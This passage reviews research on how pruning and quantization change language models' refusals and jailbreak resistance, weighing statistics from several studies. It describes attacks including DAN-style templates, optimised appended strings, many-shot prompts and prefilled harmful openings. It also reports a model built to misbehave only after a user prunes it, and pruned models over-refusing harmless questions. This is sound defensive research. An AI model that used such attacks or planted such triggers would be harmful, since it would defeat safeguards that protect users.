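With only four sparsity levels to compare, two unrelated curves would quite often peak at the same one. Sharpness alone can't explain the refusals, because the drop in entropy levelled off at 20% while the refusal rate fell sharply at 30%. The measure also leaves out the position where the model begins its answer, which is where it either refuses or starts to comply.

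In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) studied attention from that position in four models, three newer than those Hasan and colleagues pruned. They divided the attention a harmful request receives inside a jailbreak prompt by the attention it receives when sent alone. In Gemma-2-9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 as an automated attack optimised a string to append to the request. The pattern was the same in the other models and for two other kinds of jailbreak.

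They also sharpened attention directly, by dividing the attention scores by a number T below 1 before converting them into shares. For two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, the shares are normally 73% and 27%, but with T = 0.5 they become 88% and 12%. The test used only prompts that had already succeeded, so the attack success rate started at 1.00. Sharpening cut the average rate across the four models to 0.51, while a measure of answer quality fell from 83.2 to 80.7. The attack success rate fell most in Gemma, to 0.28, and least in Mistral Instruct v0.2, to 0.75, which is also the model that gained nothing from pruning.

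Hu and colleagues changed the sharpness of attention directly, so their experiment is better evidence that sharper attention protects a model than any measurement on pruned models. But they pruned nothing, so it is unclear whether the modest sharpening from pruning is enough to matter. They also point out that sharper attention may focus on the template instead of the request. The model may then fail to detect the harmful intent and write something harmless, which would count as a successful defence even though the model had processed the prompt less well.

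Hasan and colleagues also use perplexity as evidence for regularization, measuring it for each harmful task alone and inside the jailbreak templates. When the unpruned model and the 20% sparse model had similar perplexity on a task alone, the sparse model had higher perplexity on the templated version. They read this as greater sensitivity to artificial text. A simpler reading is that pruning slightly damages the model, and that the damage shows up most on unusual inputs. Perplexity on Wikipedia text also rose by 3%. In addition, high perplexity on a prompt doesn't make a model refuse it. It would help to know whether the prompts whose perplexity rose most were the ones the pruned model newly refused.

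Hasan and colleagues' last argument comes from linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. They generated data in which all the features were noisy copies of one signal, fitted the weights by ordinary least squares, and removed the 30% of weights with the lowest Wanda scores. They did this 60 times in each of 12 settings. The pruned model had a lower average error on new data in 11 settings. The difference was statistically significant in nine of those, but the improvement in those nine was only 0.03% to 2%.

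The reported errors are also hard to square with the described set-up. With n training examples, d features and noise of variance σ², the expected squared error of least squares on new data of the same kind is

σ² (n − 1) / (n − d − 1)

however strongly the features are correlated. For 1,000 examples, 20 features and a variance of 0.04, this comes to 0.041. The reported figures for that case are 1.48 and 3.52, depending on the correlation. Probably the new data differed from the training data in some way that the description omits, since the abstract mentions "domain shifts". Even taken at face value, the experiment shows that Wanda can slightly regularize a linear model, and it is a long way from there to refusals in a transformer.

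### Removing the weights that refusals use least

Wei and colleagues provide some independent support. Besides removing the weights that matter most for refusal, they tried removing those that matter least, using SNIP and Wanda scores calculated on the opening words of refusals. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds and compared it with removing weights at random.

In Llama-2-7B-chat, removing the weights that scored lowest for importance to refusal slightly improved resistance to jailbreaks that append strings to the prompt or manipulate sampling. The attack success rate on plain harmful requests stayed near zero until more than half the weights were removed. Removing weights at random harmed both safety and accuracy, so the benefit depends on which weights are removed. Wei and colleagues suggest that the weights least important for refusal may undermine it.

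In the 13B model, removing weights with low SNIP scores again helped slightly against manipulated sampling, but removing those with low Wanda scores made the model easier to jailbreak. Hasan and colleagues also used Wanda, though they pruned only attention layers.

Pruning could also produce these gains by making a model more likely to refuse requests in general, if it keeps what refusals depend on and discards much of the rest. Wei and colleagues tracked multiple-choice accuracy, which would not reveal this change.

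### Statistical strength

If the 2,250 prompts were independent trials, the standard error of the difference between two versions of a model would be at most 1.5 percentage points. An 8.5-point rise is more than five times that, so the improvement on these prompts is almost certainly real. It is much less certain how far it extends to other jailbreaks, because the prompts are ten templates repeated 225 times each, and the size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, varies between templates.

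Hasan and colleagues also chose to prune attention layers after trying MLP layers and all layers together, because pruning attention layers raised refusals the most. The headline figure is therefore the best result from several combinations of layers and sparsity, and the best of several noisy results tends to shrink when the test is repeated. They could have guarded against this by choosing the combination on some templates and measuring the gain on others.

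The judge model, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, classified all 59 validation answers correctly. A judge with a 5% error rate would do the same about one time in twenty. Errors at that rate would matter only if they affected pruned and unpruned models unequally, for instance because pruned models word their refusals differently.

The evidence from an automated attack is thinner. It succeeded on 4 of 10 prompts against the unpruned model and on none of 10 against a pruned one, for which Hasan and colleagues report p = 0.03. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if pruning made no difference. The reported value matches a test based on a large-sample approximation, and ten prompts are not a large sample. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by asking how often four successes, scattered at random over 20 attempts, would all land in the same group of ten:

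p = 2 × C(10,4) / C(20,4) = 2 × 210 / 4845 ≈ 0.09

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Even this ignores the fact that both models faced the same ten prompts. Only four prompts had different outcomes, and all four changed in the same direction. If either direction were equally likely, that would happen with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or about 0.13. With four sparsity levels in play, counting the unpruned model, there were also three chances to find a difference, and allowing for them would weaken the result further. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the attack experiment shows no significant effect, though with so few prompts it could easily have missed a real one.

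On AdvBench, the unpruned model failed 21 times in 5,720 answers, eleven for each of the 520 instructions. At 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity, it failed 16, 14 and 25 times in the same number of answers. Again, the model failed least often at 20% sparsity, and at 30% it failed more often than the unpruned model. But the drop from 21 to 14 could be due to chance, since 35 failures divided randomly between two equally safe models would split at least that unevenly about three times in ten. The unpruned model already refused more than 99.6% of the time, so pruning had little room to improve it.

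### Attacks tuned to the unpruned model

An optimised jailbreak exploits details of the model it was built for, and almost any change to the weights may stop it from working. A pruned model can therefore look safer until an attacker runs the optimisation again. Wei and colleagues found their appended strings before they removed the least safety-relevant ranks, and they name this as a possible reason for the erratic results that followed.

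In *HarmLevelBench*, Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) measured how large the illusion can be for quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, rather than for pruning. They ran several automated attacks on Vicuna-13B, tried the resulting prompts on a quantized copy, and then ran the attacks again directly on the copy. Human readers judged the answers to 56 questions.

| Attack | Original model | Old prompts, quantized copy | New prompts, quantized copy |
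|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 94.6% | 66.1% | 85.7% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 71.4% | 92.9% |
| GCG | 92.9% | 42.9% | 66.1% |

When the attacker started again, the apparent improvement shrank by about 70% for PAIR and AutoDAN, and by a little under half for GCG, the attack that appends a string of characters. Some protection therefore remained against all three. However, when Belkhiter and colleagues asked the same questions plainly, the quantized copy answered more of them, 44.6% against 33.9%.

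This objection applies less to Hasan and colleagues' main experiment. Their templates are ordinary text and work on many models, so nobody had tuned them to the exact weights of Llama-2-7B-chat. But an attacker could still write new templates for the pruned model, and nobody knows how much of the 8.5 points would then remain.

### Refusals from lost ability

A jailbreak template works only if the model can follow it, so pruning might increase refusals by slightly damaging the model. The damaged model might lose track of an elaborate role-play, notice only the harmful request in the middle, and refuse. Hasan and colleagues reply that the pruned model's benchmark scores held up and that it could still find facts in documents far longer than any of the jailbreak prompts.

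Their results for individual templates are better evidence against the idea that pruning works by making templates too hard for the model to follow. If it did, refusals should have risen most for GAME and TOMNJERRY, which they describe as among the most complex of the ten. At 20% sparsity, refusals fell by 4 points with GAME and rose by 1 with TOMNJERRY, while SIM, PERSONGPT and DAN each gained 10 points or more.

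Lost ability may do more to explain the reversal at 30% sparsity. The judge counts failed attempts as successful jailbreaks, so muddled attempts to comply lower the refusal rate. Refusals fell most on the two complicated templates, where muddled attempts seem most likely. The 30% sparse model may therefore have refused less without giving more useful help to people with harmful aims. Reporting incomplete and correct answers separately for each sparsity level would largely settle this.

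It is also possible that the 20% sparse model had become more likely to refuse any request. Hasan and colleagues' benchmarks contain no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a rise in over-refusal would not change the scores.

### Tests on newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly replicated Hasan and colleagues' result by pruning the attention layers of a newer model to between 10% and 30% sparsity and testing it on jailbreak templates. Hasan and colleagues also called for tests on larger models and with other compression methods.

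The closest result comes from Egashira and colleagues, who included an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B as a baseline. Its jailbreak success rate was 7.7% before pruning and 9.3% after Wanda pruning to 20% sparsity. If the test had 300 prompts, as those percentages suggest, 23 jailbreaks succeeded before pruning and 28 after, a difference well within chance. The result shows no sign of an improvement, but a gain of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

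In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Wanda to 50% sparsity, far beyond the range where Hasan and colleagues saw a benefit. Most attack success rates rose. For attacks using appended strings, Llama 2's rate rose from 0.09 to 0.24 when the calibration data were ordinary instructions and to 0.13 when they were refusals. Llama 3's rose from 0.01 to 0.13 with ordinary instructions and to 0.04 with refusals. Calibrating on refusals limited the damage in both models, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that it matters which weights the pruning spares.

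Other recent papers test different kinds of pruning. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that deleting whole layers from small models reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in every model family tested. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), pruning that targeted unsafe behaviour raised refusals on one dataset from 55.7% to 93.2%.

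## What ordinary compression does to refusal

Most people who prune a language model want it to run on cheaper hardware, and they may weaken its refusals without noticing. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested 17 compressed versions of two chat models. Eight were pruned to 50% sparsity with Wanda or SparseGPT, and the rest were quantized or distilled. Each version received a safety score, with 100 meaning as safe as the original. After Wanda pruning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 100.67 and Qwen-2.5-7B scored 76.67, so the same treatment apparently left Llama's safety intact but lowered Qwen's by nearly a quarter.

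They also ranked all 17 versions by safety and by how much general ability each had kept. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.04, and they conclude that you can't infer a compressed model's safety from its accuracy. Both results depend on what goes into the safety score.

### What the safety score combines

The score is an average of three ratios:

safety = (100/3) × (J/J₀ + X/X₀ + M/M₀)

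J measures resistance to jailbreak prompts, M is the refusal rate on plainly harmful requests, and X is the score on XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for over-refusal. The subscript 0 marks the original model's result. The table shows the three parts for the Wanda-pruned versions.

| Version | Jailbreak prompts | XSTest | Plainly harmful requests | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, intact | 86.97 | 57.00 | 86.97 | 100 |
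| Llama-3.1-8B, 50% | 90.97 | 61.50 | 77.85 | 100.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2:4 | 90.97 | 65.00 | 59.54 | 95.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, intact | 86.97 | 54.00 | 90.97 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 50% | 35.00 | 51.50 | 85.86 | 76.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 2:4 | 81.94 | 44.00 | 83.82 | 89.28 |

Llama's score is near perfect even though its refusal rate on plainly harmful requests fell by nine points. A gain on XSTest partly offsets that fall, but it may come from the same change, since a model that refuses less overall will also refuse fewer harmless requests. If the XSTest score is the share of harmless requests that the model answers, a version of Llama that never refused anything would still have a safety score of about 58.

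Qwen's low score comes almost entirely from the jailbreak column, the least reliable of the three. The classifier that judged those answers agreed with human readers on only 8 of 13 samples, partly because it misread refusals written in the odd formats that some jailbreaks require. It agreed with them on all 13 for plainly harmful requests. The published figures may also contain an error. Of the 19 jailbreak scores, 13 also appear, to two decimal places, among the scores for plainly harmful requests. One of these is the 86.97 given for both intact models, but no whole number of the 1,300 jailbreak prompts gives that percentage.

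The scores for plainly harmful requests are sounder evidence. All eight pruned versions refused fewer of these requests than the original did, by 5 to 27 points. Averaging each version's four performance scores and ranking the results reproduces the published correlation of −0.04 with the combined score. Repeating the calculation with refusals of plainly harmful requests alone gives 0.83 for all 17 versions and 0.79 for the eight pruned ones, while XSTest alone gives about −0.6. Versions that lost more general ability therefore tended to refuse fewer plainly harmful requests. The combined score obscured this by averaging measures that move in opposite directions.

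The advice to test safety directly still holds, because the benchmarks that developers usually report may not show the loss. Two of the distilled versions of Llama, which were first pruned structurally, kept 92% and 95% of the original's score on knowledge tests but refused only 36% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 87% for the original.

### Jailbreak rates as pruning increases

Egashira and colleagues measured five unmodified chat models as baselines for their experiments. The table gives the percentage of 300 HEx-PHI requests that received a harmful answer.

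| Model | Intact | Wanda 20% | SparseGPT 50% | Wanda 50% | SparseGPT 2:4 | Wanda 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 9.3 | 17.3 | 22.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 16.3 | 18.7 | 29.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 43.3 | 54.7 | 53.3 | 62.3 | 70.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 17.0 | 21.7 |

At 20% sparsity, the rate changed by between −1.3 and +1.7 points across all five models and three pruning methods, or at most five requests out of 300. These results show no sign of harm, or of the benefit that Hasan and colleagues reported at that sparsity, although that study used jailbreak templates and HEx-PHI consists of plain requests.

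With 50% of weights removed, the rate rose in every model under both methods, though the rises in Gemma and OLMo were small enough to be due to chance. The 2:4 pattern removes the same share of weights but raised the rate further in all ten comparisons. Because the pattern is fixed, it sometimes forces the removal of weights that an unstructured method would keep. The harm therefore seems to depend on which weights are removed as well as how many.

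The two studies agree closely on Llama-3.1-8B. After Wanda pruning to 50%, von Rad and colleagues found nine points fewer refusals of harmful requests, and Egashira and colleagues found nine points more harmful answers. The agreement is reassuring because the studies used different prompts and judges.

Pruning raised the rate less in larger models. Wanda pruning to 50% raised it by 14.3 points in Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 0.7 in the 14-billion-weight version and 2.7 in the 32-billion-weight one. With 2:4 Wanda pruning, the increases were 21.3, 10.3 and 3.0 points. These figures come from a single model family, but larger networks generally tolerate pruning better. Results from seven-billion-weight models may therefore overstate the risk for much larger ones.

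Egashira and colleagues also asked each model 1,500 ordinary questions, and all five refused more of them after 2:4 pruning. With Wanda, Qwen's refusal rate rose from 0.4% to 4.1% and Mistral's from 0.1% to 4.3%. The pruned models answered more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones, which suggests that they had become worse at telling the two apart, much as the models that Orgad and colleagues pruned became worse at judging harm. However, the judge also counted an answer as a refusal if the model asked for more information or cited its own limitations, so some of the increase may just be confusion.

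Pruning does the same harm to models that take images as well as text. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) pruned six of them to 50% sparsity with Wanda, and the average attack success rate rose in all six, by 2.8 to 15.5 points. The paper also pruned one of the six, Qwen2.5-VL, with SparseGPT and SNIP. Its attack success rate was 1.9% before pruning, 3.1% after SparseGPT, 6.4% after SNIP and 14.5% after Wanda. The Wanda version did slightly better on ordinary tasks than the SparseGPT version (88.6 against 87.3), so someone choosing between them by utility would have picked the one that gave harmful answers more than four times as often.

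### Models too damaged to give harmful answers

In tests by Egashira and colleagues, magnitude pruning to 50% lowered Qwen2.5-7B's jailbreak rate from 7.7% to 5.7%. By that measure, the pruned model was the safest version. But it solved none of the problems in GSM8K or the programming tasks in HumanEval, while the intact model solved 80% and 69% of them, respectively. The pruned model refused only 1.2% of ordinary questions, so it had not become generally cautious. Most likely it could no longer write an answer coherent enough for the judge to call harmful.

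A multiple-choice test might not have revealed the collapse. The same model scored 51.3 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question. That is well below the intact model's 71.8 but about twice the score expected from guessing.

General damage doesn't guarantee a low jailbreak rate either. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 22.5 on five benchmarks after magnitude pruning to 50% and 22.1 after 2:4 pruning with Wanda, so the two versions look about equally damaged, but their jailbreak rates were 4.7% and 29.3%. The Wanda version was close to guessing on MMLU and solved under 2% of the GSM8K problems, but it could evidently still produce text that a judge recognised as harmful. The jailbreak rate doesn't show whether any of that text was accurate enough to help someone.

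Other measures of good behaviour can also improve as pruning damages a model. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compares small and compressed models, found that 2:4 pruning with Wanda raised Llama-3.1-8B's fairness score from 36% to 72%. The model's score for ethical judgment fell from 81% to 60%, and its robustness to altered inputs fell from 72% to 47%. Von Rad and colleagues also saw one fairness measure rise in 2:4 models, and suggest that those models were failing to follow the instruction to state a preference between social groups. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) found that toxicity scores fell at high pruning ratios, but warns that the text may only have become flatter and less coherent.

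### Pruning compared with quantization

Two early studies from 2024, *Decoding Compressed Trust* and *Beyond Perplexity*, scored compressed models on several kinds of safety and trustworthiness. According to Chhabra and Khalili's summary, they found that quantized models lost almost nothing on these measures, while pruned models became less safe.

Newer results mostly agree. Von Rad and colleagues tested six quantized versions, and their refusal rates for plainly harmful requests stayed within about three points of the original. Lin and colleagues averaged scores for ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. Every pruned version of three models with seven or eight billion weights scored 1 to 10 points below its original, while quantizing one of the three, Qwen2.5-7B, to four bits changed its average by less than half a point. Lin and colleagues recommend against using pruned models where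 trustworthiness matters.

Their benchmark did not test refusals or jailbreaks, though, and its average is hard to interpret. The intact Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 64.9 and the intact Qwen2.5-7B only 55.2, almost entirely because the smaller model's fairness score is much higher. Quantization can also weaken refusal. The quantized copy of Vicuna-13B that Belkhiter and colleagues tested answered more plain harmful questions than the original.

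The methods also differ in how much memory and time they save. Von Rad and colleagues found that removing half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights with unstructured Wanda made the model only 2% faster and left its memory use unchanged. Pruning in the 2:4 pattern made it 72% faster. This kind of pruning also does the most damage to refusal. Four-bit quantization cut the model file from 15 to 5.4 gigabytes.

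### The refusal direction after compression

To find out why pruning does more harm, Chhabra and Khalili recalculated the refusal direction in each compressed version of Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The calculation gives one candidate for each combination of a layer and one of the last few token positions in the prompt. They kept the candidate that best suppressed refusals when removed and best produced them when added.

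A single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model. Removing it made the models answer far more harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Pruning had therefore not destroyed the mechanism, but the direction itself had changed. Chhabra and Khalili compared it with the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the four quantized models, the direction came from the same layer and token position as before, and the similarity was at least 0.99, while the pruned models varied much more.

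| Model and pruning method | Similarity to original | Same layer and position | Attack success with appended strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Wanda calibrated on ordinary instructions | 0.54 | No | 0.24 |
| Llama 2, Wanda calibrated on refusals | 0.35 | No | 0.13 |
| Llama 2, magnitude | 0.34 | No | 0.35 |
| Llama 3, Wanda calibrated on ordinary instructions | 0.90 | Yes | 0.13 |
| Llama 3, Wanda calibrated on refusals | 0.73 | No | 0.04 |

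Before pruning, the attack success rates in the last column were 0.09 for Llama 2 and 0.01 for Llama 3. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that the shift in direction explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones.

Their own results fit this explanation poorly. In both models, calibrating Wanda on refusals moved the direction further than calibrating on ordinary instructions did, yet it left the model harder to attack. If the shift were what weakened refusal, the model with the larger shift should have been easier to attack.

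The low similarities may also partly reflect how the direction was chosen. If two candidates work almost equally well, slight damage to the model could change which one is selected, and directions from different layers or positions can differ even within an unpruned model. The one pruned model whose direction came from the same layer and position as before also had the highest similarity, 0.90. Comparing candidates at a fixed layer and position in both models would show whether the direction itself rotated or a different candidate was selected. Even the lowest similarity, 0.34, is far above chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.02.

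### Safety examples in the calibration data

The simplest way to protect refusal is to include refusals in the calibration data, so that the pruning method can identify which weights they use. This limited the damage in the Wanda-pruned models that Chhabra and Khalili tested. A similar result in mathematics suggests that the approach also works for other abilities. When von Rad and colleagues calibrated SparseGPT on reasoning problems instead of the usual web text, the pruned Llama-3.1-8B scored 55% on GSM8K, up from 37%.

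How much calibration data can protect a model's safety depends on the pruning method. Egashira and colleagues showed that someone can build a model that seems normal and misbehaves only after a user prunes it. They tested whether calibrating on harmful requests paired with refusals would protect the user. With SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, this calibration cut the jailbreak rate from 86.7% to 3.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 89.3% to 1.0% in OLMo-2-7B. With Wanda, the rate fell only from 93.0% to 90.3% in Qwen and rose from 80.7% to 86.7% in OLMo.

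This is probably because SparseGPT, unlike Wanda, also adjusts the surviving weights to fit the calibration data, which pulls the pruned model back towards refusing if the data contain refusals. However, the SparseGPT models lost another three to four points on general benchmarks. These models had also been tampered with, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary models, where there is much less harm to undo.

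### Repair during and after pruning

Patel and colleagues tried to protect refusal while the model is running by adapting a method that prunes afresh for each batch of prompts. The original method runs a small sample of the tokens through a few layers, then drops the input channels (columns of a weight matrix) that seem to matter least for that batch. Their version also compares the sample's activations with stored averages from harmful and benign prompts. If the activations are closer to the harmful averages, it reserves 30% of the channels for those most active on harmful prompts.

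At a pruning ratio of 30%, this raised refusal rates in all three models tested. In the model that gained most, the refusal rate on a set of adversarial prompts was 0.57, compared with 0.38 for the original method and 0.32 for random pruning. The safeguard only works if a prompt's harmfulness shows in the model's activations, so a jailbreak that looks benign at that stage would get the ordinary pruning. The channels most active on harmful prompts also may not be the ones that produce refusals, since some may only be responding to the subject matter.

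Li, Yi and colleagues repair the model after pruning by restoring a few weights. They first find the attention heads whose removal most changes the model's internal response to harmful requests. Within those heads, they restore individual pruned weights (which they call neurons) that score high for safety and just missed the cutoff for utility. This is close to the reverse of the set difference method, in which Wei and colleagues removed weights that score high for safety but not for utility.

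The repair restored fewer than two weights for every 10,000 that pruning had removed. In Qwen2-VL, restoring under two weights per million lowered the attack success rate from 22.2% to 16.8%, about a third of the way back to the intact model's 6.8%. Across most of the models and pruning methods, the repair recovered between 15% and 49% of the lost safety. One model recovered 104%, but it had lost only 2.9 points. These results support the idea that utility-based pruning removes some weights that matter disproportionately for refusal. They also suggest that much of the damage lies elsewhere, since most of the repaired models remained clearly less safe than the originals.

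Chhabra and Khalili's repair works on the refusal direction. In one layer of the pruned model, they change each matrix W that writes to the activations:

W′ = W + α r rᵀW

Here r is the original model's refusal direction and α is a small constant. The added term strengthens the matrix's existing output along r, whereas removing the direction would delete that output. In the Llama 2 model calibrated on ordinary instructions, the success rate of appended strings fell by 41%, which would take it from 0.24 to about 0.14, still above the intact model's 0.09. Accuracy on five benchmarks hardly changed.

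Most of the other improvements were smaller, and some of the figures are hard to reconcile with the test. For one Llama 3 model, they report an 18% fall in a success rate of 0.01 on plain requests. With 100 prompts, a rate of 0.01 is a single success, so the only possible fall is to zero.

### Testing a pruned model before use

Safety tests have to use the pruned model, at the same sparsity and in the same pattern that its users will run. Results for the original model don't carry over, as the jump between 20% sparsity and the 2:4 pattern shows. They also offer no protection against a model that someone has built to misbehave after pruning. Changing the calibration data is another reason to test again.

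Developers should score plainly harmful requests and jailbreaks separately, because pruning can affect a model's responses to them differently. They should also run any automated attack from scratch against the pruned model. The tests should include ordinary questions and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Otherwise a developer could mistake a model that refuses everything for a safe one, or miss that the model has become worse at recognising harm.

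A low jailbreak rate means little unless the model can still write coherently. Tasks such as word problems and programming test this better than multiple-choice questions do. Reading a sample of the answers will catch most cases where a judge has mistaken nonsense for refusal or compliance.

Developers should test refusals in every language the model will serve. After Wanda pruning to 50%, Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% of its English accuracy on academic questions but only 62% of its Bengali accuracy. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that the neurons a model needs for refusal differ between languages, so pruning calibrated on English text could preserve refusals in English but damage them in other languages.

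Finally, the number of prompts limits what a test can detect. OLMo-2-7B's jailbreak rate rose from 3% to 5% after SparseGPT pruning to 50% sparsity, but with 300 prompts that is a rise from 9 harmful answers to 15, which could easily be chance. A developer would need about 1,500 prompts for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size at the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

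## The case that harmful generation is the separable part

Compression methods remove the weights that matter least for general tasks, and any damage to refusal is a side effect. Orgad and colleagues (April 2026, later revised) instead looked for the weights a model needs to write harmful answers, and removed those. They tested three chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion, made all three less harmful under jailbreaks and left most of their general ability intact. If this result holds, an attacker who got past a pruned model's refusals would gain much less, because the model would struggle to write the harmful answer.

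### Signed importance scores

To obtain harmful answers for scoring, Orgad and colleagues pruned a copy of each model so that it no longer refused, and gave it 412 of AdvBench's instructions. They then scored every weight with a version of SNIP that keeps the sign:

I(W_ij) = average over answers of W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij

where L is now the loss on a harmful answer instead of a refusal. A negative score means that the harmful answer would become less probable without the weight, so the weight supports harmful answers. A weight with a positive score suppresses them. Wei and colleagues averaged absolute values, which mixes the two kinds together.

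Here are four weights scored on two harmful answers:

| | Weight A | Weight B | Weight C | Weight D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the first answer | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Score on the second answer | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Signed average | −0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Average of absolute values | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Needed for ordinary tasks | No | No | No | Yes |
| Outcome | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept |

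C ties for first place by absolute value, but it supports one answer and suppresses the other, so removing it would have no effect on average. Keeping the sign favours weights that push in the same direction across many harmful answers. D supports harmful answers most strongly, but it stays because ordinary tasks depend on it. The researchers find weights like D by scoring the weights on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, this time with absolute values. They then exclude them from pruning with the same set difference as Wei and colleagues.

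The published settings suggest that protecting weights needed for ordinary tasks makes a large difference in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the list of top harmful-answer weights contained 0.004% of the model. If the researchers pruned no more than 0.001% of the model, they left at least three quarters of the list in place because those weights were also important for ordinary tasks. In Qwen2.5-32B, the list contained 0.0007% of the model, and they pruned most of it.

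### Harmful answers under jailbreaks

The table gives average StrongREJECT scores before and after pruning. Most tests used five categories of HEx-PHI requests, which played no part in choosing which weights to prune. The many-shot attack, tested on HarmBench, begins the prompt with 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
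|---|---|---|---|
| Translation plus a role-playing instruction | 0.24 → 0.00 | 0.15 → 0.00 | 0.34 → 0.00 |
| Appended string | 0.28 → 0.00 | – | – |
| Encoded request | – | 0.14 → 0.02 | 0.11 → 0.03 |
| Many-shot | 0.43 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.02 | 0.24 → 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions | 0.30 → 0.04 | 0.20 → 0.08 | 0.22 → 0.15 |

(The dashes mark attacks that did not work on the intact model.)

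Most of these falls are large, but the protection can disappear quickly. With four invented exchanges in the prompt, the pruned Llama model scored 0.004, compared with 0.13 for the intact one. With 16, the pruned model scored 0.25 and the intact one 0.22, so pruning no longer helped, though it did again with longer prompts. Both pruned Qwen models stayed below 0.05 throughout.

The results of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions are also less reassuring than the table suggests for the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B. On plain English requests, the intact model scored about 0.10 before fine-tuning and the pruned version 0.01. From those starting points, fine-tuning raised both scores by about the same amount, 0.13 and 0.14. In Llama, it raised the intact model's score by 0.27 and the pruned model's by only 0.03.

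The hardest test combined two attacks. The researchers removed the model's refusals with a separate round of pruning and supplied the opening words of a harmful answer. The harmful-answer pruning cut Llama's score by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35. Qwen2.5-14B ended at 0.13 and Qwen2.5-32B at 0.46. Both Qwen models probably started near 0.7, because they stayed near that score when the researchers pruned the chosen weights only in the first half of the layers. That would make their reductions about four fifths and a third.

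Under the same combination of attacks, reductions were much larger on the AdvBench instructions that the researchers held back to compare settings. They were between 82% and 95%, while accuracy on trivia questions fell by at most five points. Part of the gap may come from picking the best of many settings, but some of the effect evidently did not carry over from AdvBench to a different set of requests.

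A pruned model whose refusals are intact tends to refuse even after someone supplies a harmful opening. If its refusals are also removed, it often writes fragments or repeats a single letter, so the low StrongREJECT scores under the hardest test partly measure incoherence. This incoherence was mostly limited to harmful requests. A judge model rated the coherence of Llama's trivia answers at 0.94 both before and after pruning, and Qwen2.5-14B's at 0.94 before and 0.93 after.

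### Losses on ordinary requests

General ability fell by more than these coherence ratings suggest. On the six multiple-choice tasks that Wei and colleagues used, Llama's accuracy dropped from 0.63 to 0.58 and Qwen2.5-14B's from 0.66 to 0.62. Llama kept 80% of its above-chance accuracy and Qwen kept 86%. Both also lost four points on trivia questions. Across a wider set of benchmarks, including mathematics and programming, instruction following dropped the most. Orgad and colleagues trace this drop partly to over-refusal and infer that some of the removed weights normally suppress refusal.

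They tested for further side effects by asking harmless questions about personal finance, where models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama refused 2% of these questions before pruning and 70% afterward. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but now often began with an apology, in 73% of replies from the 14-billion-weight version and 46% from the larger one.

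### Random weights, next-ranked weights and trivia

Removing this many weights at random does almost nothing to a large model. The researchers confirmed this by removing random weights that matched the chosen ones in size and in number per matrix, which changed neither harmfulness nor utility. This rules out sparsity alone as the cause, but the test is easy to pass because few individual weights affect the model's behavior.

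A harder test kept the top-ranked weights and removed the next group on the list. This also reduced harmfulness, but by less than removing the top-ranked weights did. The difference was modest in Llama and large in the Qwen models, and it grew as the attacks got stronger. In Llama, removing the lower-ranked group also damaged instruction following more. The scores therefore rank weights in a meaningful order, but no sharp line separates the weights that support harmful answers from the rest.

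Orgad and colleagues also tested whether their method could cut out any ability, not just harmful generation. They scored weights on the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions and pruned in the same way. As factual accuracy fell, the models' capacity for harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. They conclude that factual knowledge is not separable in the way harmful generation is, but allow that other abilities might be.

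The comparison has two weaknesses. Harmful instructions require facts, but trivia answers don't require a willingness to cause harm, so damage to factual recall should affect harmful answers more than damage to harmful generation affects trivia answers. Factual recall is also a broad ability, and a narrower behaviour, such as writing verse, would have made a fairer comparison.

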